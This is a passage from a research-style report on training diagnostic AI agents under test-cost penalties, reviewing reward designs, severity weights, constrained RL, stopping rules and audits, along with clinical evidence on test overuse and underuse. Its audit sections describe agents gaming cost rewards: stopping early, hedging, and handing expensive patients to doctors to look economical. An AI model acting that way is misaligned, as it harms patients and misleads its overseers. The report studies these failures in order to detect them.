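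Asking the right number of questions did not improve the results. The average reward was lower at a weight of 0.1 than with no credit. Asking questions can add little in the dosing clinic, because even the optimal policy beats the best fixed treatment by only 0.075, and the agent apparently did not make good use of what it learned. The right weight also differs between clinics. A weight of 0.2 produced too many questions in the dosing clinic but about half the optimal number in the pain clinic.

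Another weakness is that a test can reduce uncertainty but have no value of information, as in the example of the patient with a 95% chance of disease A. Murphy and Saenz acknowledge this and suggest rewarding a question for its chance of changing the best action.

The formula can also penalise the discovery of a warning sign. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of an emergency, and the first abnormal finding raises it to 32%. The finding is vital, but it makes the agent less certain, so entropy rises by 0.43. At a weight of 0.2, the agent loses 0.086, nearly as much as the penalty for asking three questions. It can recover the loss by asking more questions until the emergency is almost certain, but not if it stops after one. An informative question still earns positive credit on average over all patients, but the agent is penalised mainly in the few cases where the patient turns out to be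 in danger.

### Training questions and decisions separately

Murphy and Saenz also split the training into two phases. In the first, the agent can only ask questions, and its reward depends on how well the findings reveal the patient's risk. In the second, it can only choose an action based on those findings, and its reward is the value of that action. The second reward does not include the penalty for asking questions, so stopping early no longer raises the reward for a decision.

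At its best point, this agent earned 0.248 on the high-risk patients and came close to the optimal reward for both of them. The researchers picked that point by looking at the test cases, so the result overstates how well the method works. By the end of training, the reward on high-risk patients had fallen back to 0.158 and the number of questions had risen to 5.0.

Most of the harm fell on low-risk patients. The agent came close to the optimal reward for 4% of them, down from 48%, because it kept asking questions they didn't need. In a real clinic, some of those questions would be blood tests and scans, and testing healthy people produces false positives.

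### Dangerous cases missing from the examples

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the agent sometimes tries. To test this, Murphy and Saenz removed high-risk patients from the conversations that the agent imitates before reinforcement learning. The agent never started emergency treatment when they removed all of these patients, but did so in 21% of attempts when they kept 30% of them.

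On a larger test set of 200 patients, the second agent earned a high average reward of 0.337 per case, but it earned −0.285 on the 14 high-risk patients. Reinforcement learning with the uncertainty credit raised the high-risk figure to 0.092 but lowered the overall average to 0.236. Before this training, the agent came close to the optimal reward at least once in twelve attempts for all 14 high-risk patients. Afterwards, it did so for only two. With separate training for questions and decisions, it did so for five.

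A developer should therefore check that the training examples include enough dangerous cases before adding a price on tests. Otherwise the agent will already handle emergencies badly when the price is added, and later training may not fix this.

### Weighting a miss by its severity

An obvious remedy is to increase the penalty for missing a dangerous disease. In the abdominal pain case, asking three questions lowers the reward by 0.09, while skipping them lowers it by 0.75 for each emergency. If only emergency patients need the questions, skipping them gives a higher average reward whenever fewer than 12% of patients are emergencies. If the loss for each emergency were ten times as large, that threshold would fall to 1.2%.

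In *CRS-Triage*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested weights of this kind on a program that assigns emergency patients to one of five levels of urgency. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than she is, and over-triage means rating her as more urgent. The researchers used records from a collection of 418,100 emergency visits and varied how much more heavily they penalised under-triage than over-triage.

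| Penalty for under-triage relative to over-triage | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% |

Raising the severity weight from 1 to 3 reduced under-triage by 3.4 percentage points and increased over-triage by 2.5 points. Raising it from 3 to 5 reduced under-triage by only another 1.6 points and increased over-triage by another 3.4. The pattern was similar in a second set of records. This is good evidence that severity weights change decisions in the intended direction. However, the program receives all its information at the start and orders no tests, so the result doesn't show that an agent would learn to ask the right question before deciding.

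Severity weights may also have little effect in the usual version of GRPO, which divides reward differences between attempts by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a developer multiplies the value of every action for the emergency patient by ten, the gap between good and bad attempts grows tenfold, but so does the standard deviation. The advantages are still about +1 and −1 after the division, so the emergency has no more influence on training than before. To increase its influence, the developer would have to drop the division or show the agent dangerous cases more often.

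Developers can also apply the weight when choosing between finished systems. In *LLM-guided evolution*, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the higher-scoring versions. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) scores programs for one triage task on a combination of overall accuracy and the share of emergencies caught.

A developer can also state the weight in the prompt. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reanalysed a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of emergencies. They asked models separately for the probability of an emergency and for a recommendation. From the answers, they worked out how many unnecessary referrals each model's recommendations implicitly treated as equal to one missed emergency. If a miss is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, for example,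 a model should refer anyone whose probability of an emergency is above one in eleven.

All the models ranked the patients well by urgency, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powers ChatGPT Health. When told that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, GPT-5-mini referred a roughly 50% higher share of emergencies than ChatGPT Health did, without making more unnecessary referrals. Much of the problem was therefore the threshold for referral, which a prompt could change. The prompt had less effect on Claude models and hardly any on small models that answered without reasoning first.

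Older models are even less reliable. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman was at high risk of diabetes. They varied the stated cost of a miss relative to a false alarm and worded the instruction in three ways. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording responded correctly both to a higher cost for misses and to a higher cost for false alarms. Both were larger models given the original wording, and neither responded correctly to both changes when the instruction was reworded. These models did not reason before answering, so the result may not apply to current models, but a developer who relies on a prompt that states costs should test several wordings.

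### Capping missed disease

A developer can cap how often the agent misses a diagnosis instead of deciding how bad each miss is. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build such a cap into GRPO. The cap might be missing no more than 2% of emergencies. After each batch of cases, the training program compares the agent's miss rate with the cap. It raises the penalty for a miss if the rate is too high and lowers it if the rate is below the cap, so the agent can concentrate on ordering fewer tests.

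If the program adds the reward and the penalty before dividing by the standard deviation, raising the penalty also changes how much everything else counts. Girgis and colleagues standardised the reward and the penalty separately before combining them, which kept the agent closer to its limits. They tested this on a small grid world with lava to avoid, a driving benchmark and mathematical problems, but not on patients.

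The rarity of emergencies would be a serious problem in medicine. Zhan and colleagues use 16 cases in each training update. If 5% of cases were emergencies, an update would contain fewer than one on average, and the measured miss rate would jump between 0% and 100%. The program would need to average the miss rate over many updates or train on a higher proportion of emergencies than a real clinic sees.

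Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, apply limits to a diagnostic agent after its training. Their program monitors an agent as it diagnoses emergency patients with abdominal pain. At each step, the program estimates the chance that the agent's current diagnosis is wrong, then lets the agent stop, makes it continue with its next proposed test, or hands the patient to a doctor. Wu and Rus look for the cheapest stopping rule that keeps errors to at most 25% of the patients the agent diagnoses and has it diagnose at least 70% of all patients. Without the second limit, the agent could avoid errors by handing nearly every patient to a doctor.

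On 367 patients, the agent was wrong in 16.9% of the cases it diagnosed, compared with 30.8% when it decided for itself when to stop. It also ordered fewer tests, 0.68 per patient instead of 1.53. Part of the improvement came from passing 21% of patients to a doctor. The agent's error rate was still 6.3 percentage points lower than that of a version that could also pass patients to a doctor when its confidence was low.

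These results are exploratory, since Wu and Rus had already seen the patients' diagnoses while developing the method. The rule met both limits in only six of the 20 ways they divided their development data. More tests did not reliably help the agent, which was wrong for 28.3% of patients when it used their history alone and 34.3% after every available test, so missed diagnoses do not always result from too little testing.

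A limit on average error also gives little protection to patients with a rare disease, since an agent could miss every case of it and still stay well within a 25% limit. Wu and Rus found failures for individual diagnoses and do not claim safety for any subgroup. A cap meant to prevent missed emergencies has to limit the error rate among emergency cases.

### Making some tests free

Developers could also exempt certain tests from the penalty, such as a troponin test for a patient with chest pain. This appears to be untested, but some indirect evidence suggests it would change what an agent orders. When researchers greatly overpriced blood counts for LA-CDM, it almost stopped ordering them, so agents respond to the price of a single test. In the dosing clinic, an uncertainty credit with a weight of 0.1 roughly cancelled the penalty for useful questions. The agent then asked roughly the right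 number of questions, but its results did not improve.

Zhan and colleagues' reward goes further by favouring correct diagnoses that specialist reports support. Their agent had obtained at least half of the available test evidence in about seven in eight of its correct diagnoses. But the reward applies this preference to every patient with images, whether or not the suspected disease is dangerous.

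The main risk of an exemption is that the agent orders the exempt test for every patient. Nothing would discourage this in a simulator where unneeded tests never cause false alarms. An exemption would be safer if it applied to a combination of complaint and test, so that troponin was exempt for crushing chest pain but not for a sore wrist. Clinicians would have to list these combinations, but a list covering only the most dangerous conditions would be much shorter than a reference work-up for every case.

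### Auditing an agent trained to save money

An audit should report results for each risk group separately, with enough high-risk cases to support a conclusion. If an agent handles two high-risk patients correctly, its true miss rate could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. To establish that the rate is below 5%, it would have to handle 59 such patients without a miss. If high-risk patients were as rare as in the pain clinic's test set, finding 59 would take nearly 1,800 randomly chosen cases, so it makes more sense to collect high-risk cases deliberately.

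High overall agreement can hide severe under-triage of the most urgent patients. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five language models on emergency triage, and each was within one urgency level of the correct answer more than 82% of the time. Yet Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate, put only 1.6% of patients in the most urgent level, where 16.8% belonged. The audit should also break results down by patient group, because some groups already receive too little testing.

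Agents should be evaluated on single attempts, because a patient gets only one. In the prescription clinic, the agent trained on outcome minus price still came close to the optimal reward for every high-risk patient in at least one of twelve attempts, but its average reward on those patients had fallen sharply to 0.032.

Murphy and Saenz also check how the agent reached its decisions. Their list of faults includes:

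- *Early stopping*, when the agent acts before it has the findings that the decision requires. They count separately the cases in which it asks nothing relevant, and watch for a habit of stopping after one question.
- *Unsupported escalation*, when the agent chooses an urgent action without evidence for it. This can make results for high-risk patients look good, as the aggressive treatment in the dosing clinic did.
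- *Hedging*, when the agent keeps choosing a middle option, such as admission, that is acceptable for most patients but wrong for an emergency.
- *Over-gathering*, when the agent asks far more than the optimal policy, especially of low-risk patients.

Outside a simulation, there is no optimal policy to compare the agent with. Clinicians could instead list the minimum findings it should gather for a few dangerous complaints. An auditor could also show the agent the results it did not ask for and record how often it changes its diagnosis. If it changes often, the agent is stopping too early.

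When an agent misses emergencies, Yamin and colleagues' method can help find the reason. The auditor asks the agent for the probability of an emergency separately from its decision. If the agent ranks patients well by that probability but acts too late, a different threshold may correct this. If it ranks them badly, it either lacks the test results it needs or cannot interpret them, and changing the threshold will only trade misses for false alarms. Yamin and colleagues also recommend reporting a model's results over a range of priorities, because a single setting can make a good model look unsafe or a bad one look acceptable.

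Developers should compare agents' costs at equal accuracy. An agent that spends half as much but misses more disease may be no more efficient than the original agent with a limit on its tests. Developers can check this by training agents at several test prices, plotting accuracy against spending, and comparing spending where accuracy is equal, both for all patients and for high-risk patients.

The comparison becomes harder when agents can hand patients over to a doctor. The cheapest stopping rule that Wu and Rus tried ordered no tests. It diagnosed 85% of patients, and its error rate among them was 20.2%. Their main rule diagnosed 79%, with an error rate that was not much lower, at 16.9%. Of all patients, 17.2% received a wrong diagnosis under the cheapest rule and 13.3% under the main one, but the main rule sent more people to a doctor. Wu and Rus count each handover as a fixed charge, and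 the ranking of the methods by cost depends on its size. An audit would need to include the tests that the doctor then orders, or an agent could appear economical by handing over its most expensive patients.

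## What clinical research finds about overuse and underuse of tests

Doctors order many unnecessary tests and omit many that patients need. Both errors matter for diagnostic agents, which often learn from doctors' records and may hand their hardest cases back to doctors. Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied heart attack testing in one emergency department and found that doctors tested low-risk patients who could hardly benefit, while leaving many high-risk patients untested. Choosing patients better could therefore reduce both errors, but cutting everyone's tests equally would probably reduce overuse and worsen underuse.

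### Three ways to count unneeded tests

Researchers usually measure overuse by comparing patients' records with a guideline, by searching insurance claims, or by checking how often a test finds anything.

A guideline audit can take the patient's symptoms into account. However, Duddy and Wong (2018) point out in *Explaining variations in test ordering in primary care* that auditors can judge a test only where a guideline exists, and that their verdict is only as reliable as the guideline. They add that it may be impossible to say, even afterwards, whether a test was inappropriate for an individual patient.

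Estimates of overuse also depend on how strict the audit criteria are. *The Landscape of Inappropriate Laboratory Testing* (Zhi, Ding and colleagues, 2013) pooled 42 studies covering 1.6 million test orders. Overuse was 44.2% in audits that required a clear reason for each test, and 12.0% in audits that counted a test as overuse only if there was a reason against it. MedExAgent's reward resembles the stricter audits, since it penalises every test the agent orders that is not in the source case.

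Insurance claims cover far more patients but contain little beyond codes for diagnoses and procedures. To deal with this, *Evaluation of Low-Value Diagnostic Testing for 4 Common Conditions* (Radomski, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) used both a broad and a narrow count of low-value tests among 1,022,987 US veterans who received care from the Veterans Health Administration in 2015. For back pain, the broad count included any imaging within six weeks of the diagnosis, because most back pain gets better in that time. The narrow count left out patients whose records had a code for a warning sign, such as cancer or nerve damage.

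| Condition | Low-value test | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fainting | Head scan or ultrasound of the neck arteries | 21.0% | 13.9% |
| Back pain | Back imaging | 18.4% | 5.8% |
| Headache | Head scan or brain-wave recording | 13.3% | 8.7% |
| Sinusitis | CT scan of the sinuses | 4.9% | 2.5% |

The percentages are shares of the patients with each condition. The 63,195 veterans in the broad count for back pain were 18% of those with back pain but only about 6% of the whole sample. A study that reported the share of back scans that were unnecessary would give a third figure, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. Claims are also a poor source for measuring underuse, because a test that nobody ordered leaves no claim.

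Test yield is the share of tests that find something relevant. *Characterizing and quantifying low-value diagnostic imaging internationally* (Kjelle, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 370 studies, 213 of which used yield to identify low-value scans. In one study, 93% of referrals for a lower-back MRI followed guidelines, but only 13% of the scans showed anything a doctor could act on. Nearly all of these scans would count as appropriate under the guidelines, though most might count as low-value if judged by yield.

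A test with a low yield can still be worth doing, because the rare finding may be serious. The review lists routine head CT after a minor head injury as low-value, with relevant findings in 2% to 7.4% of patients. But even a 2% chance of a dangerous bleed could justify a scan.

### How much testing is unnecessary

Articles on imaging often state that 20% to 50% of scans are unnecessary. Waite, Brady and colleagues (2026) still give this as the current estimate in *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*. Kjelle and colleagues quote the same range from earlier publications, but the share of low-value scans in the studies they reviewed ran from 2% to 100%.

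The range is a weak guide to imaging as a whole because Kjelle and colleagues looked for studies of low-value imaging, so they mostly collected examinations that somebody suspected of being useless. Most of the studies (262 of 370) were retrospective chart reviews. Figures from single institutions also vary widely. Waite and colleagues cite one academic hospital where 26% of elective outpatient scans failed to meet guideline criteria, but at the Mayo Clinic 7.6% of thyroid ultrasounds were inappropriate.

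Zhi and colleagues found an average overuse rate of 20.6% for laboratory tests. The rate was 43.9% for a patient's initial tests and 7.4% for repeats, and the difference remained after they adjusted for how strict the audit was. Diagnostic agents mostly order initial tests, so the higher figure is more relevant to them, though it comes from only 18 measurements.

In the newest large study, roughly three in ten of 898,365 Medicare patients aged 67 or older received at least one of 25 low-value services in a year (reported in HealthDay, 2026).

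Money and fear of lawsuits can't fully explain overuse. Radomski and colleagues note that the veterans' doctors aren't paid per service and are protected from malpractice suits, yet they still ordered low-value tests. Differences between medical centres explained only 1% to 4% of the variation, depending on the condition, so most of it must come from differences among doctors and patients within a centre.

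### Tests that patients needed and did not get

Researchers have studied underuse much less. Zhi and colleagues found only 18 measurements of it, compared with 114 of overuse, but the average rate of underuse was higher, at 44.8%. The two rates have different denominators, because overuse is a share of the tests doctors ordered and underuse is a share of the tests they should have ordered.

Suppose both rates applied to the same doctors. Of every 100 tests they ordered, about 21 would be unnecessary and 79 necessary. Those 79 would be 55% of the tests their patients needed, so the doctors would have left out about 64 more, or roughly three missing tests for every unnecessary one. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from different tests and clinics, and researchers probably look for underuse where they expect to find it.

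O'Sullivan, Albasri and colleagues (2018), in *Overtesting and undertesting in primary care*, reviewed 63 studies with 357,171 patients in 15 countries. Echocardiography, an ultrasound of the heart, was both underused and overused. Between 54% and 89% of patients with heart failure did not get an echocardiogram when guidelines called for one. In other studies, 77% to 92% of echocardiograms were unnecessary, for example as a routine check around the time of an operation in people without heart symptoms.

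None of the 63 studies measured both overuse and underuse of the same test. The echocardiography figures therefore come from different doctors, sometimes in different countries. They could mean that individual doctors make both errors, or that some doctors test too much and others too little.

Many of the underuse studies probably also miss the worst cases. In 23 of the 63, researchers started with patients who already had a diagnosis, such as chronic lung disease, and checked whether those patients had received the test that should confirm it. Someone whose doctor never suspected the disease would not appear in such a study.

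### What an unneeded test can set off

An electrocardiogram is cheap and painless, but it can lead to a cascade of further care. In *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram for Cataract Surgery* (2019), Ganguli and colleagues studied 110,183 Medicare patients without known heart disease who had cataract surgery. The surgery poses so little risk to the heart that a routine electrocardiogram beforehand has little value, but 11.3% of the patients had one.

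Patients who had a tracing went on to have 5 to 11 more tests, treatments, specialist visits or other events per hundred patients than similar patients who had none. These additional events cost Medicare an estimated $35 million a year, on top of about $3.3 million for the tracings themselves. A cost penalty based only on the fee for the tracing would therefore cover less than a tenth of the total. Doctors may have ordered tracings for patients who looked less healthy, which would exaggerate the difference. The range is wide because it is uncertain which events should be counted.

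Waite and colleagues report that 20% to 40% of CT and MRI examinations produce incidental findings, which are findings that nobody was looking for. They also describe a survey of 376 US internists, of whom 86.7% said that incidental findings had harmed their patients. The harm was psychological in 68.4% of the responses and physical in 15.6%. The survey did not measure how often a scan causes such harm. About a third of the internists said that the original test was often inappropriate.

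Waite and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 14 randomised trials in which tests for symptoms with a low risk of serious illness did very little to reduce patients' worry. Doctors had to test between 16 and 26 patients to prevent one later visit.

### The harm of a missed diagnosis

Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues estimate in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (2023) that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables about 795,000 Americans a year. They multiplied the number of new cases of major vascular disease, infection and cancer by rates of error and serious harm from earlier studies, then scaled up the result to cover all other diseases. Their plausible range was 598,000 to 1,023,000, and more conservative assumptions gave 549,000.

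Nobody counted these patients directly, so the total depends on whether error rates from a limited set of studies hold for the whole country. It is also hard to tell how many patients would have died or become disabled even with a prompt diagnosis. Emergency physicians disputed a related estimate from a 2022 federal review, also led by Newman-Toker, that misdiagnosis in emergency departments causes about 250,000 deaths a year. They objected that the figure came from a single death among about 500 patients in a Canadian study.

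*Mining Misdiagnosis Patterns from Biomedical Literature* (2020) cites an older estimate that 12 million Americans a year may experience a diagnostic error, and that half of these errors could cause serious harm. This estimate is far higher than 795,000, partly because most errors that could cause serious harm do not actually do so.

More testing would have helped only some of these patients. Doctors also miss diseases by misreading a result or by never considering the right diagnosis. Zhi and colleagues cite a review of outpatient malpractice claims in which one claim in eight involved a failure to order a laboratory test or interpret one correctly. Hofmann points out that overuse can also contribute to missed diagnoses, because unneeded tests lengthen the wait for patients who need testing.

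### Both errors in one emergency department

Most heart attacks happen when a blockage stops the blood supply to part of the heart. To confirm a blockage, a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries (catheterisation) and can open the blocked artery with a small tube called a stent. Doctors sometimes first order a stress test, which makes the heart work harder to reveal any shortage of blood.

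Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large teaching hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered one of these tests in 2.9% of the visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients were then treated for a blockage. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, based on what the hospital knew when the patient arrived, and then used it to sort other patients by risk.

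Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the model only to find groups in which doctors might have made mistakes. They then checked for mistakes by looking at the test results of the tested patients and the later health of the untested ones.

On average, the tests cost $89,714 for each year of life they saved, which is reasonable value by American standards. But the cost was $46,017 in the highest-risk fifth of tested patients and $1.35 million in the lowest-risk fifth. At a limit of $150,000 per life-year, the hospital should have dropped 62% of its tests. In the 2019 version of the study, this figure was 49%.

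Yet doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk group. Among the 0.15% of untested patients with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or received a late diagnosis of heart damage within 30 days. Common clinical rules recommend considering a test when the chance of a serious heart problem in that period exceeds 2%. The four highest-risk groups, which together made up 6.9% of untested patients, all had rates above that threshold.

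Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a picture of risk. The version of their model that best matched doctors' decisions used 49 pieces of information, while the version that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to chest pain. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients. Doctors are presumably more likely to miss a heart attack that causes only nausea or weakness.

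### Could the doctors have been right?

It is risky to treat every disagreement between the model and a doctor as the doctor's mistake, because the model lacks some information that doctors have, such as whether a patient is pale and sweating. Taken literally, the model's predictions implied that tests would have found 2,738 more blockages among high-risk untested patients, about ten times as many as doctors had found in the same part of the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider that implausible. When they added patients' electrocardiograms, which the doctors had seen, to the model's inputs, its estimate fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients. They therefore base their case on what later happened to patients.

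Frailty doesn't account for all of the undertesting. Doctors might also have recognised the danger in some untested patients but judged them too frail for a stent. They would still normally have ordered an electrocardiogram, because it helps them choose drugs and decide how closely to monitor the patient. Among the highest-risk untested patients who had no electrocardiogram, 4.3% had a serious heart problem within 30 days, more than twice the threshold.

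The strongest evidence comes from comparing shifts, because some teams test more than others and which team a patient sees depends largely on when she arrives. Overall, patients who arrived during high-testing shifts were no healthier afterwards. But among the highest-risk patients, the death rate over the following year was about 2.5 percentage points (roughly a third) lower on the highest-testing shifts.

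This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because high-testing teams may also have given better care in other ways. But if they had, lower-risk patients should have benefited too. The calculations of value assume, based on trials, that a stent reduces the harm of a blockage by a quarter. The data are more than ten years old, and the shift comparison comes from one hospital.

A second analysis, of 4.4 million Medicare visits across the United States, also found both overuse and underuse. About 53% of the tests were poor value, and the number of patients who needed a test but didn't get one was at least 18% of the number tested. Claims data lack electrocardiograms and the timing of shifts, so this analysis is better evidence for the general pattern than for the exact figures.

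### Knowledge and experience

If errors of judgement cause both overuse and underuse of tests, doctors who know more should make fewer such errors. In the July 2026 study, Jonathan Vandergrift and colleagues at the American Board of Internal Medicine tested part of this idea by comparing 7,089 general internists' scores on the board's knowledge assessment with the care their Medicare patients received.

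| Patients who received a low-value service in the year | Doctors in the lowest quarter for knowledge | Doctors in the highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 25 services | 31.0% | 28.6% |
| Diagnostic or preventive testing | 10.4% | 8.7% |
| Cancer screening | 13.8% | 12.3% |
| Imaging | 13.8% | 13.2% |

The relative gap was widest for diagnostic and preventive tests (16%) and small for imaging (4%). Testing for triiodothyronine, a thyroid hormone, in patients with an underactive thyroid was among the individual services with the largest gaps.

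Knowledge seems to help, but even the best-informed doctors gave low-value care to more than a quarter of these patients. The study is observational, and better-informed doctors may work in better-organised clinics or see different patients. The researchers also work for the organisation that runs the assessment. More importantly, the study counted only unneeded services, so it can't show whether the same doctors also missed fewer diseases.

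In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's data, with each additional year of experience, doctors tested the lowest-risk patients slightly less and the highest-risk patients 0.58 percentage points more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that skilled doctors are better at choosing whom to test, rather than simply testing less.

### Differences between racial and ethnic groups

Black patients in US emergency departments receive fewer tests than White patients with similar complaints. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* covers 3,683,055 visits in four states between 2016 and 2018, all by patients who left with a diagnosis that only described a symptom, such as chest pain or fainting. Among patients sent home, the odds of having received a related scan, endoscopy or stress test were 0.74 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, after adjusting for insurance,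 local income and the hospital. If doctors had tested 35% of White patients, for example, they would have tested about 28.5% of Black patients at that ratio. Among patients admitted to hospital, there was no difference.

A patient with a vague final diagnosis probably had a normal test result, so the gap may mean that White patients receive more unneeded tests, that Black patients have more missed diagnoses, or both. The data are not enough to separate these explanations, because the researchers did not track outcomes for untested patients. The gap was about the same when they grouped patients by their complaint on arrival, so it isn't due only to how doctors recorded the final diagnosis.

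Earlier findings are less consistent. In a review of 59 studies, White patients received more low-value care on 43% of the outcomes, minority patients received more on 12%, and the groups did not differ on 45%. A 2023 study of Medicare patients found that Black patients were more likely than White patients to receive low-value tests for acute complaints, but less likely to receive low-value screening. A group that receives fewer tests overall can still receive low-value ones.

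These differences make past care a biased measure of what patients need. Suppose 100 White patients and 100 Black patients all need an abdominal CT scan, but doctors ordered it for only 90 of the White patients and 75 of the Black patients. An agent that must match the records would be penalised for ordering the scan for the other 10 White patients and 25 Black patients, who also needed it.

The recorded diagnosis can be wrong for the same reason. If a doctor sent a patient home with a diagnosis of indigestion without testing her, an agent that correctly diagnosed a heart attack would lose points for the test and get no reward for the diagnosis. Removing race from the data would not correct these labels. A better check is to follow patients after the visit, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did, though their hospital's records would miss most of the problems patients took to another health system.

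### Choosing better or simply testing less

At a threshold of $150,000 per life-year, Mullainathan and Obermeyer would drop 62 of every 100 tests that doctors in the heart attack study order and, by their most cautious estimate, add about 16 for high-risk patients who now go untested. Testing would fall by 47%, and nearly a third of the tests performed would be new.

Whether this reduces missed heart attacks depends on what the dropped tests would have found. Even in the lowest-risk tenth of tested patients, about 1% had a blockage that led to treatment. If 4% of all the dropped tests would have found such a blockage, the hospital would miss between two and three. At least 16% of the new tests would have to find one to make up for that. This seems achievable, since 55% of tests in the highest-risk tenth found one, although untested patients are probably at lower risk than the model predicts.

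Doctors who test less do not make this kind of selection. The table compares the quarter of shifts with the least testing to the quarter with the most.

| Share of patients tested | Lowest-testing shifts | Highest-testing shifts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-risk patients | 0.4% | 3.0% | 87% |
| Highest-risk patients | 5.8% | 32.3% | 82% |

On the low-testing shifts, useful tests fell by nearly as large a proportion as useless ones. The table probably exaggerates the differences between shifts, because each patient's own test helped determine which group her shift fell into. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer classified each patient's shift using only the other patients' tests, the testing rate for a typical high-risk patient ranged from 16.8% to 19.9%. Their estimate of 16 additional tests uses the same grouping as the table, so it may also be too high. This is less of a concern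 in the Medicare data, because each hospital's testing rate is based on many more visits. In those data too, hospitals that tested less did so for patients at every level of risk.

In *Overuse and Underuse of Health Care*, Baicker and Obermeyer describe a similar problem with payment. High fees encourage doctors to provide care that patients don't need, while low fees may restrict care that they do need. Changing the fee alters how much care doctors provide but doesn't help them identify which patients to test.

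A cost penalty on a diagnostic agent works in a similar way. It leads the agent to drop the tests it expects to be least useful, so the result depends on how well the agent judges risk. If the agent recognises a likely heart attack in a patient with nausea, it will keep her test and drop one for somebody with harmless chest pain. It may do the opposite if it has learned from doctors to give chest pain too much weight.

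## What happened when doctors were made to order fewer tests

The most convincing way to cut unneeded tests is a rule that identifies patients who can safely go without one. In a French trial, such a rule reduced the share of patients who had a CT scan for a suspected lung clot from 23% to 13%, and doctors later found one missed clot among 962 patients. Showing doctors the price of tests made no difference in the largest trial. Charging patients for care reduced how much they used, but they gave up useful care about as readily as useless care. A cost penalty on a diagnostic agent is more like a charge than a rule, because it applies regardless of the patient's risk.

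### Showing doctors the price

*Effect of a Price Transparency Intervention in the Electronic Health Record* (Sedrak, Myers and colleagues, 2017) describes the PRICE trial, which covered 98,529 patients at three hospitals in Philadelphia. The researchers randomly chose half of 60 groups of laboratory tests. For a year, doctors who ordered a test from that half saw its Medicare fee on the screen, while tests in the other half showed no price.

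Penn Medicine's *Displaying Lab Test Costs in Electronic Health Records Doesn't Deter Doctors* reports that, in the year before prices were displayed, doctors ordered 3.93 tests per patient per day from the half of the tests that would later show them. Once the prices were on screen, they ordered 4.01. Orders for the other tests rose from 2.31 to 2.34. After adjustment, displaying prices was associated with an increase of 0.05 tests per patient per day, which could easily be due to chance but is the opposite of the intended effect.

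Doctors ordered slightly fewer of the most expensive tests and slightly more of the cheapest. Sedrak and colleagues suggest that doctors may have misjudged what the tests cost. A doctor who learns that a blood count costs $8 may well take that as a reason to order one.

They offer two other explanations. The prices appeared beside both necessary and unnecessary tests, so doctors may have learned to ignore them. Many doctors also enter a repeating daily order when a patient is admitted, so they would see the price only once. At one of the hospitals, 91% of the trainee doctors blamed this habit for unnecessary tests. In intensive care, where plans change too fast for repeating orders to be much use, showing prices was associated with a drop of 0.16 tests per patient per day. This result was exploratory, and testing rose by 0.13 among the other patients.

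Earlier studies had been more encouraging. Roedbro and Jervelund (2025), in *The effect of displaying laboratory test prices on physicians' ordering behaviour*, cite two older reviews in which 10 of 15 and 7 of 9 studies found a significant drop in spending or orders. All five European studies in their own review reported a reduction. But the drops were 10.7% to 22% in the three studies that lasted two months and only 3.7% to 6.1% in the two longer ones, so the effect probably wears off.

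*Effect of a price display intervention on laboratory test ordering behavior*, one of the longer studies, involved 154 Dutch family doctors whose ordering screen showed the prices of 22 tests, including TSH. Monthly orders fell from 67.2 to 63.3 per 1,000 patients.

Most of these studies compared the same clinic before and after the change, which can mislead. In a French intensive care unit, tests per admission fell from 13.6 to 11.1 once doctors saw prices. But the average stay also fell, from ten days to seven, which works out to a rise from about 1.4 tests per day to 1.6.

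None of the five European studies measured patient safety, and PRICE's main outcomes were tests and fees. These studies therefore do not show whether displaying prices leads doctors to miss disease.

PRICE is also a poor guide to whether a cost penalty will work. A doctor who sees a price loses nothing by ordering the test anyway, whereas a penalty in training changes the agent's behaviour, and the change persists when no price is shown. A list of fees in a model's prompt is closer to a price display. An agent that orders one test at a time also has no repeating orders, so training penalises every test.

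### Making patients pay

People spend less on medical care when they have to pay for more of it themselves. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the RAND Health Insurance Experiment randomly assigned American families to insurance plans ranging from free care to one where families paid 95% of their bills, up to $1,000 a year. *Cost Sharing for Medical Care Services* (Newhouse, 1984) reports that families with free care spent about 50% more than those on the least generous plan.

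The researchers then checked what kind of care people had given up. They sorted medical conditions into seven categories by how well outpatient care works for them, according to RAND's *The Health Insurance Experiment*. *Use of Medical Care in the RAND Health Insurance Experiment* reports equivalent reductions in highly effective and rarely effective care. If patients could tell useful care from useless care, the charges should have cut mostly the useless kind. The charges deterred people on low incomes more than others, and poor children especially.

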